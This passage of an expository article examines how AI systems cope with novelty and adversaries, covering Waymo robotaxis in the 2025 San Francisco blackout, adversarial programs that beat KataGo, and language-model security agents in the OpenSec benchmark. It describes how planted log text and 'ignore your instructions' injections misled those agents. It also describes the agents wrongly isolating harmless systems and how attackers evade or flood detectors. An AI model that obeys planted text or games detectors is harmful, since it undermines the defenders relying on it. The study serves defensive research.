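Shashikumar and colleagues suggest linking the two kinds of signal. Hospitals could track the weekly or monthly share of indeterminate cases and revise the model if that share rises. After a successful revision, the new patients would resemble the stored examples, so the system would stop flagging them and be as confident as before, until the next change. The errors of Perth's weekly retrained model followed a similar path, peaking at an average of 5.0 beds a day in the third quarter of 2021 and falling to 1.3 by the second quarter of 2024, lower than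 before the pandemic.

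## Robotaxis in the San Francisco blackout of December 2025

Most of the hospital models could not detect that their patients had changed. Driverless taxis in San Francisco did respond to an unusual situation on December 20, 2025, when a power cut put out many of the city's traffic lights. Some of the taxis stopped at dark intersections and sent requests for human help, as designers usually hope a cautious agent will. By evening, stopped taxis were blocking streets that fire crews and an ambulance needed.

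The cars belonged to Waymo, whose software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where each vehicle halts and then takes its turn. Sometimes the car also sends a request for a person to confirm that it can go, and waits for the answer. Three days later, Waymo wrote in a blog post, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the blackout, but that a "concentrated spike" in requests had created a backlog.

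### The afternoon and evening

The best evidence is in two filings to the California Public Utilities Commission, which issues permits for robotaxi services. Waymo (2026) gave its timeline in January, and the city used its own records to reply in February in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). The table below also uses the power company's start time for the blackout, from Smart Cities Dive, and a text message from Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

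| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:09 p.m. | The outage begins. A fire at a substation eventually cuts power to nearly a third of the city. |
| 2:20 p.m. | The first fire crew reaches the substation and has to move a robotaxi that is blocking traffic. |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts calling some cars back because its own buildings have lost power. |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise far above their usual number. |
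| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out. A stopped robotaxi delays it by 40 minutes. |
| 5:43 p.m. | A dispatcher calls Waymo about a car blocking the way to another fire, and is still on hold ten minutes later. |
| 5:46 p.m. | The mayor texts Waymo's co-chief executive about a car blocking a fire truck. |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service. |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city receives more reports of problem robotaxis than at any other time that day. |

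Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the blackout area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and after over 96 percent of these stops the car eventually drove on by itself. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, counts at least 63 cases in which somebody had to fetch the car. Its report of a city hearing mentions over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that is the number of stops, and some cars stopped more than once.

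Waymo points out that congestion and other drivers caused some of these stops. Even if every stop had happened at a dark signal, more than three quarters of the 7,000 crossings would have involved no long stop. The cars therefore handled most dark signals well, and a minority of long stops caused the problems.

City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times, and one spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. The SFMTA identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, Waymo cars blocked public transit vehicles, delaying one by 41 minutes. The agency considers these figures too low because its staff had more urgent work than writing reports.

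The city's records also show that the backlog was not the only cause of the problems. A robotaxi was in the fire crew's way more than two hours before requests surged, and complaints peaked after Waymo had stopped taking passengers. Suspending a service does not clear the streets at once, since the cars still have to park or return to base through the same traffic.

### How a car asks for help

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how people assist their driverless vehicles from a distance. In its reply, Waymo described a process that works roughly as follows:

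1. The car meets an ambiguous situation and sends a request, sometimes even when it could confidently proceed.
2. The system assigns the request to a free agent with a certificate for that type of question.
3. The agent supplies a piece of information or suggests a path.
4. The car decides whether to use the advice. It controls its own steering and brakes throughout.

An agent normally answers a car's request within seconds, and in the vast majority of cases the car resolves the question itself before the answer arrives. But Waymo designed its cars to wait at dark signals until an agent had dealt with the request. A waiting car still monitors the road and can brake, but it doesn't enter the intersection.

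In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argues that a car's classification should depend partly on what it does while it waits. A car that keeps moving safely or gets itself to a safe state deserves to be called highly automated, but a lower rating is arguably more accurate for one that merely pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver would not. Aurora (2026) says that its driverless trucks perform a safe maneuver, such as pulling off the freeway, when a request goes unanswered. Waymo describes a similar fallback for a lost connection. In the blackout, the answers were slow rather than absent, and some cars stayed where they were.

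If a car may request confirmation even when it is confident, a request does not prove that the car was uncertain. Waymo says it introduced the confirmation checks "out of an abundance of caution" when it first deployed its cars. At least part of the caution at dark signals therefore came from a hand-written rule, like the Monopoly player's cash reserve.

All seven companies refused to disclose how often their cars request remote help, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Waymo said only that its cars need help less often per mile than they used to, and that it will adjust its staffing accordingly. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents are on duty worldwide at any time, for 3,000 vehicles and more than 400,000 rides a week. That is about 43 cars per agent, and about 34 rides for every hour an agent works.

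### When every car asks at once

An invented example shows how a staff that seems large enough can fail. Suppose a city has 500 robotaxis and each requests help once every two hours on average. The staff receives 250 requests an hour and can answer 600. If the cars run into difficulties independently, the hourly number of requests has a standard deviation of about 16. Demand would have to rise by 22 standard deviations to exceed capacity, which will practically never happen by chance.

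If a blackout makes each car send four requests an hour, 2,000 requests arrive every hour and the backlog grows by 1,400 an hour. After about 21 minutes, unanswered requests would outnumber cars.

The backlog levels off before then, because a waiting car sends no new requests. If W cars are waiting, the other 500 − W send 4(500 − W) requests an hour. The backlog stops growing when this equals the 600 requests an hour that the staff can answer, which gives W = 350. Then 70 percent of the fleet is stopped, and each car waits 35 minutes for an answer. About 300 cars would be waiting within the first half hour.

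To keep up with requests during the blackout, the company would need more than three times its normal staff. It could instead withdraw 350 cars, since the other 150 would send only 600 requests an hour. Zoox, a rival company, told Markey that it makes fewer robotaxis available if its agents have too much to do.

The calculation of 22 standard deviations fails because the cars run the same software in the same city, so one event can prompt the same request from all of them. A larger fleet can make this worse. A fleet of 5,000 cars would normally make 2,500 requests an hour, with a standard deviation of 50, so a staff able to answer 2,750 would seem large enough. In a blackout, that staff could answer only 14 percent of the fleet's 20,000 requests an hour, while the smaller fleet's staff could answer 30 percent of the requests from its own cars.

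The theorems about mentors limit how often one agent asks for help, but not how many copies of it ask at the same moment. Learning may add to the danger. If cars need help less often and the company therefore employs fewer people to provide it, fewer will be available when something surprises the whole fleet.

It is unclear whether Waymo simply had too few people. If all 829 cars had asked for help at once, 70 agents (a staffing figure from two months later) would have had about 12 requests each. At half a minute per request, they could have answered them all in six minutes. But few agents may have had the right certificate, and a car might have asked again at the next intersection. Smith suspects that companies manage their queues badly, which can cause longer delays than a shortage of staff alone. He also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so answering requests in the wrong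 order would have left cars stuck. At the hearing, Waymo declined to disclose how long its cars had obstructed traffic.

### A failure of management

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure" because Waymo could not help so many cars at once. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars started having trouble. He warned that thousands of robotaxis could block the roads after an earthquake.

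Waymo gave its own explanation at the March 2026 hearing, which The Voice of San Francisco reported. Chinmay Jain, who directs the driving behavior product team, blamed the scale of the blackout combined with the system's caution at intersections where every light was out. Sam Cooper, from the incident response team, said Waymo had not halted everything at once because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations. He accepted full responsibility for poor communication with the city. The power company's estimates of when the lights would return had also been too optimistic.

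In its filing, Waymo called the blackout "a novel challenge." The number of cars sending requests in the same hour was new, but the cars already had a rule for dark signals and had used it during smaller outages. No car could detect that number from its own camera, and each request looked ordinary on its own. Only the company could see the total, which supports Koopman's diagnosis.

His remedy would have been harder to apply than it sounds, because according to Waymo the cars had no notable trouble until about 5 p.m. Once requests surged, Waymo took 55 minutes to suspend the service, while in the invented fleet most of the damage is done within 30 minutes. A company that waits for a queue to form may therefore act too late, and it would do better to withdraw cars when it learns of the blackout.

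William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, argued instead that the jams could have cleared if the cars had been free to proceed without a human check. Skipping the check would be reasonable if remote agents nearly always approved the crossing, but Waymo has not published how often they did. Human advice can also make a car less safe. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after a remote agent gave it incorrect information.

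### Better informed or less cautious

By the end of January 2026, Waymo had made two technical changes. An internal alert now warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, and the company can mark a region as blacked out, which gives cars there more context and reduces requests. Waymo also told the city that it had given its hotline staff more training and introduced a system for handling the most urgent problems first.

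The alert is a novelty signal for the whole fleet, like the Toronto hospitals' monitor, and it warns managers rather than the cars.

The blackout marker gives the cars useful information. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 signal in 1,000 is dark on an ordinary day, and that a car fails to see the light on 1 working signal in 10,000. When the car sees no light on an ordinary day, there is a 9 percent chance that the signal is working. In a region where 80 percent of signals are dark, that chance falls to about 1 in 40,000. A car that asked only because it might have missed a red light can now stop asking without taking a greater risk.

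The update probably made the cars better informed but also less cautious, because the agents had also been checking whether it was safe and appropriate to cross. The marker does not show whether a police officer is directing traffic or other drivers are ignoring the four-way rule, and both are more likely in a blackout. A car that skips the check is less cautious about those dangers. Waymo wrote that it was refining the checks "to match our current scale" and that its cars would cross "more decisively," which suggests that it also wanted to reduce the burden of these requests.

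Being less cautious may still have been right. If a check prevents as much harm, on average, as a one-minute delay causes, it is worth making when the answer takes ten seconds. When the answer takes 35 minutes, the delay causes 35 times as much harm as the check prevents. Most of that harm can fall on people outside the car, such as a patient waiting for an ambulance, so a car that accounts only for its own risk of a collision will wait too readily.

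### Roadworks and floods

The blackout marker helps only with blackouts. In August, The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reported that cars in 15 US cities kept meeting situations for which they had no script. Clark's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (2026) reported that holiday gridlock in San Francisco in July stranded robotaxis until some ran out of battery power.

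In some of these situations, the cars were not cautious enough. Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June because its software had failed to recognize closed freeway ramps and construction zones. When the software doesn't recognize a closure, nothing prompts the car to request help. In November, three of the company's cars drove into another active construction zone. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

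Waymo's cars have shown both too little caution around floodwater and too much. After some drove into flooded roads in Texas in May, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles and tightened their weather restrictions. When a storm flooded parts of San Francisco on November 18, several cars stopped at the water. Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026) reported that Waymo had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet in advance, but the mayor still counted at least five stranded cars. One blocked a passable lane, forcing other drivers into deeper water. According to Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026), remote staff needed half an hour to move another.

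Regulators have focused on the support companies provide for their cars. The SFMTA wants the state to require companies to make emergency plans scaled to their fleets and test them in exercises with the city. Bilal Mahmood, the city supervisor who called the hearing, contrasted the nearly hour-long wait on Waymo's hotline with the 30 seconds he said state law requires. California will introduce fines in 2028 for robotaxis that obstruct emergency vehicles, according to TuttoTech's *Waymo sospende i robotaxi a San Francisco dopo numerosi blocchi* (2026). Such fines would make companies bear some of the cost when a car stops in a bad place, which would give them a reason to withdraw cars sooner.

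Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) reported that Waymo suspended its San Francisco service at 4 a.m. on November 23, before the next storm, explaining that responsible operation "means knowing when to stay off the roads." The company based the decision on a weather forecast, after several days of talks with the mayor's office, and did not wait for its cars to request help.

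## Go programs and security agents facing an adversary

Unlike the blackouts and storms that a robotaxi meets, an adversary deliberately creates new situations that target an agent's weak points. Contests with adversaries should therefore show most clearly whether a hostile world keeps an agent careful. In the best-studied contest, over the board game Go, the losing program kept predicting with near certainty that it would win.

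### Opponents trained to beat KataGo

Go players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture enemy stones by surrounding them. KataGo, a program far stronger than any human, learned the game by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then explores how play might continue. Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move.

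Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs solely to beat KataGo. Each adversary practiced against a frozen copy of KataGo. It could use the copy's network to evaluate any position but could not see the network's weights. The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13 percent of the computing used to train KataGo. The researchers then gave KataGo a rule against early passes, and the same adversary lost all 1,000 games.

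Training a new adversary against the defended version produced a different attack. The adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. It won 95.7 percent of games against the defended KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. At ten million visits, which can take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer, KataGo still lost 36 of 50 games.

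The adversary loses to human amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick from its games and, without a computer's help, used it to beat a top-ranked KataGo program more than 90 percent of the time.

### Nearly certain of winning while losing

For most of a game it lost, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning was typically above 99 percent. The estimate then collapsed, often just one move before the adversary captured the ring, so it gave little warning of the loss. The adversary's own estimates were less confident and changed much more slowly.

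When KataGo estimates a 99 percent chance of winning an ordinary game, it may well win 99 times in 100. Training rewards the adversary for finding the exceptions and steering play toward them. Without the passing rule, KataGo won fewer than 3 percent of its games against this adversary at 4,096 visits, so a constant estimate of 50 percent would have predicted the results better than its own estimates did.

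Uncertainty would have been useful, because a Go program can respond to it by searching longer. Longer searches did help KataGo somewhat, cutting the adversary's win rate from 97 percent at 4,096 visits to 72 percent at ten million. But a program that searched longer only when its uncertainty was high would not have done so in these games.

Some of the network's internal signals did reflect the danger. Wang and colleagues compared two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a complete ring and one without, and found that a few signals differed strongly between them. Somebody who already knew about rings might have built an alarm from those signals, but other designers would not have known which signals to use, just as designers of image classifiers cannot tell in advance which features will reveal a new object.

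The frozen program also didn't learn from its defeats, so it could keep losing in the same way without becoming more careful unless its developers updated it.

### New attacks on defended programs

In December 2022, KataGo's developers set 0.08 percent of its training games to start from positions in which the ring attack was already under way. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defense and two others. One alternated between training an attacker and training a defender for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's network, which combines information from small neighborhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

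The table includes the passing rule for comparison. Numbers in parentheses are KataGo's visits per move, where the researchers give them.

| Defense | Old attack's win rate before | Old attack's win rate after | Newly trained attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule against early passes | 99.9% (no search) | 0% | 100% (no search) |
| Training on ring positions, May 2023 network | 97% (4,096) | 0% (32) | 47% (4,096) |
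| Training on ring positions, December 2023 network | 97% (4,096) | 0% | 65% (4,096) |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | 97% (4,096) | a few percent | 42% (65,536) |
| Vision transformer | 97% (4,096) | 2.5% (512) | 78% (65,536) |

Each defense worked against the attack its designers already knew but failed against an opponent trained afterward. Most of the new attacks used another kind of ring, with differences that hardly matter to a human player. One attack was of an entirely new kind. It induced the December 2023 network to give away two stones for no benefit, and won 91 percent of games at 512 visits. KataGo's developer added examples of the latest attacks to the training games in February 2024, but another new adversary beat the May 2024 network in 56 percent of games at 65,536 visits.

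The defenses did make attacks require more compute. After the nine rounds, a new adversary with less than 5 percent of the defender's training compute won 81 percent of games at 512 visits but only 4 percent at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program fully.

Later work has improved the networks but has not shown that they can withstand new attacks. In 2025, Ju, Wu and colleagues, in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, combined the two types of network and reduced the ring attack's estimated success from 70 to 24 percent. But they measured this on 24 recorded games, so no adversary could adapt to the new design. KataGo's main training run switched to transformer networks in August 2026. The project rates its networks by games against one another, which would not reveal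 a weakness they all share.

These defenses were meant to correct KataGo's evaluations of particular positions rather than make it less certain of them. The project has also worked on uncertainty, and since June 2023 its networks have had improved outputs for predicting error. The December 2023 and May 2024 networks came after that change and still lost.

### Security agents that act too soon

Language models made the opposite mistake when they had to respond to simulated break-ins. Barnes (2026), in *OpenSec*, gave four models the job of an incident responder, who investigates an attack on a company's computers and tries to contain it. Each model handled 40 episodes of up to 15 steps. At each step it could

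- investigate, by searching logs or opening an email or alert,
- contain, by isolating a computer, blocking a web domain or resetting a user's account, or
- submit a report and finish.

Meanwhile, another language model played the attacker and advanced through five stages, from a deceptive email to an attempt to steal data. Every scenario contained text planted to mislead the responder. Barnes scored only what the models did, not what they wrote in their reports.

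The main measure is the false positive rate, the share of episodes with at least one wrong containment action. Another is the share of containment actions that a model took only after obtaining trusted evidence about the target. The fourth column below is the number of episodes with a wrong containment action divided by the number with any containment action.

| Model | Episodes with any containment | Episodes with a wrong containment | Wrong containment when it acted | Actions preceded by trusted evidence |
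|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 70% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 75% | 57.5% | 77% | 42.9% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 72% | 39.2% |

All four models found the real threat whenever they acted, but they often shut down something harmless as well. GPT-5.2 typically began acting at about step 4, while Sonnet 4.5 waited until about step 11. Barnes interprets Sonnet's lower rate as partial restraint. The fourth column suggests that most of this restraint came from acting less often, since Sonnet made a wrong move about as often as DeepSeek when it did act. Each model ran 40 episodes, so small differences between them mean little.

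Holding back also let attacks progress. Barnes (jbarnes850, 2026) reports in *frontier security agents lack restraint* that Sonnet took no containment action in 15 of its 40 episodes, and that the attacker reached the data theft stage in all 15. The post extends the test to eight models, whose false positive rates ranged from 45 to 97.5 percent. Sonnet 4.6 checked trusted evidence before 72 percent of its actions, more often than any other model, yet it took a wrong action in 92.5 percent of episodes.

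These rates sound worse than they are because they count every episode with a mistake, even if the model's other actions in it were correct. By Barnes's own ratio, each of the original four models took roughly 43 wrong actions for every 100 correct ones. This casts doubt on the post's claim that GPT-5.2 would create more incidents than it resolves.

The setup may also have led the models to act hastily. The instructions listed every containment tool with examples of its use, and the models could not ask a person. According to OpenSec's leaderboard (2026), answers were limited to 600 tokens, roughly 450 words, and extended reasoning was not requested. Newer models allowed to reason at greater length might do better.

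Caution is hard to define for a security agent. Isolating a suspicious computer resembles the safe stop that designers want from an uncertain agent, but it can take down a service that people need. Waiting for more evidence is also cautious, but it can let the attacker finish. An agent that becomes more uncertain therefore still needs some other reason to choose one over the other.

A human reviewer can help with both errors. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) simulated responses to 73 attack cases over two days. With a person reviewing every alert, the defenders contained 32 cases, with a median time of 28.7 minutes, and the reviewer handled 76 alerts a day. In the automatic version, a language model isolated whatever it classified as malicious with at least 80 percent confidence, closed alerts it classified as benign and sent the rest to a person. This version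 needed 6 reviews a day and had a median time of 8.9 minutes, but it contained only 17 cases.

About 2 of the model's 16 daily containment actions were wrong. Raising the required confidence to 95 percent still left 1.3 wrong actions out of 14, so the model was very confident in many of its mistakes. It also closed some real attacks as harmless. The person saw only the alerts the model passed on, so they could not correct those errors.

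### Avoiding an alarm or wearing it out

An adversary who knows how a novelty signal works can exploit it in two ways. The first is to attack without setting it off. Suppose a detector catches 90 percent of attacks, and the adversary can test variations of an attack on a copy of it. If each variation has an independent 10 percent chance of passing, the adversary needs ten tries on average to find one that passes. If the detector catches 99 percent, the average is a hundred tries. Average accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how well a detector protects against an adversary who can keep testing.

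*SecRespond* (2026) tested 23 language models as security agents on ten compromised cloud computers. The models reliably found problems that alerts had flagged, but they struggled to find intrusions that had triggered no alert. No model fully detected and repaired the damage on any of the ten machines.

The second way is to set the alarm off with harmless but unusual events until people ignore it. Suppose a security team can examine 100 alarms a day and normally receives 20, one of which is real. If an adversary adds 1,980 false alarms and the team picks 100 at random, it has only a 5 percent chance of examining the real one.

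Ignoring the alarms can then be rational. Suppose examining an alarm takes 1 unit of effort and catching an attack saves 500. Each examination saves 25 units on average when 1 alarm in 20 is real, but only 0.25 when 1 in 2,000 is. The team could raise the alarm's threshold to get fewer alarms, but a real attack would then need less disguise to get through.

An adversary can exploit the caution of an agent that acts on alarms by itself. Barnes warns that attackers could plant evidence to make a security agent shut down healthy systems. In the original study, planted text that resembled a genuine security notice or log entry led the models to use its contents in an action in 15 to 25 percent of episodes. Crude commands telling the models to ignore their instructions worked in at most 7 percent.

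Defenders can respond by grouping similar alarms, and a sudden flood of them can itself reveal an attack. Keeping the detector secret makes it harder to test attacks in advance, but this protection is incomplete. The ring attack, trained only against KataGo, also won 6.1 percent of games against another strong program, Leela Zero. New defenses also become targets. In simulated attacks on a walking robot, *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026) found that automated attackers eventually targeted the newest defense itself.

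### Guarantees for a learner that may abstain

Under some conditions, a learner can limit its mistakes even when an adversary chooses many of its inputs. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) introduced the standard model. In each round, the learner receives an input that was either drawn at random or chosen by an adversary, and it is not told which. It predicts one of two labels or abstains, and then sees the correct label. Every wrong prediction counts against it, but an abstention counts only if the input was drawn at random.

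The guarantees need several conditions:

- The true rule belongs to a class that the learner knows, and this class has a finite VC dimension d, the measure of simplicity used for mentors' policies.
- Every label is correct, even when the adversary chose the input.
- The natural inputs are independent draws from one distribution that never changes.

The strongest result also requires the learner to know that distribution. Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, prove that for any positive number β, a learner can then ensure that over T rounds

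mistakes ≤ d · ln(1 + β) / ln(4/3), and expected abstentions on natural inputs ≤ 2T/β.

This holds no matter how many inputs the adversary adds, even if the adversary reacts to everything the learner does. The limits for a million rounds and d = 1 are as follows.

| β | Most mistakes possible | Expected abstentions on natural inputs, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 20,000 |
| 1,000 | 24 | 2,000 |
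| 1,000,000 | 48 | 2 |

For example, the mentor stops the boat when the river is above a certain level. The learner doesn't know this level, but it lies between the highest level at which sailing was right and the lowest at which stopping was right. Let p be the chance that a natural river level falls in this gap. The learner tracks 1 + βp, which measures its remaining uncertainty.

1. When a new level falls in the gap, the learner calculates what this quantity would become under each possible label.
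2. If both results would be more than three quarters of the present value, it abstains.
3. Otherwise it predicts the label that would leave the larger value.

A wrong prediction therefore cuts the quantity by at least a quarter. The quantity starts at no more than 1 + β and never falls below 1, which limits the number of mistakes. The learner abstains only when p is below 1/β, so it seldom abstains on natural levels.

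An adversary who keeps choosing levels inside the gap can therefore make the learner abstain endlessly, but can't make it err endlessly. The argument from a hostile world holds here because hard cases keep coming, the learner recognizes them, and its caution prevents mistakes. But the learner recognizes them because it knows every rule that might be true. If the river followed a rule outside the learner's class, the learner could be wrong without having any doubt.

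The worst-case number of errors rises sharply if the learner doesn't know what natural inputs look like. In *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, Edelman and Goel (2026) prove that mistakes and abstentions on natural inputs must in that case add up to at least the order of √T in the worst case, even when d = 1. In their proof, the inputs come in about √T blocks of different kinds. Only one block is natural, and the learner can't tell which. For a million inputs there are about 1,000 blocks, so each abstention has a 1 in 1,000 chance of counting as an error. Each prediction has at least about a 1 in 2,700 chance of being wrong, so the learner should expect at least about 370 errors whatever it does.

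Blanchard and colleagues show that if the adversary must choose its inputs in advance, the learner can trade mistakes for abstentions. For any α from 0 up to 1, it can keep its mistakes over T rounds to the order of T^α and its expected abstentions on natural inputs to the order of d · T^(1−α), and no learner can do better in the worst case. Ignoring constants, a million rounds with d = 1 could mean 1,000 of each, or 32 mistakes and 32,000 abstentions.

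Their guarantees are weaker against an adversary that reacts to an uninformed learner. For rules that draw a straight boundary in ten dimensions, one term in the limit on mistakes is about 50 billion after a million rounds, again ignoring constants, so the limit is not useful for a run of that length.

Knowing the natural distribution may not be enough in practice either. Edelman and Goel note that a simple way to estimate the probabilities such a learner needs would take about T^d samples, up to a constant factor in the exponent. KataGo's developers can generate as many ordinary games as they want, but KataGo has only one network's estimate rather than a list of every rule for judging positions that fits those games.

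The theory also assigns no penalty to abstaining on an adversary's input, so it leaves out the burden of flooding. Blanchard and colleagues give an example where this makes sense. A processor can guess which way a program will branch and start work early, or wait until it knows. If it waits on an input planted by an adversary, it is no slower than a processor that never guesses. But when a security agent abstains on 1,980 planted alerts, its team has to read them all.
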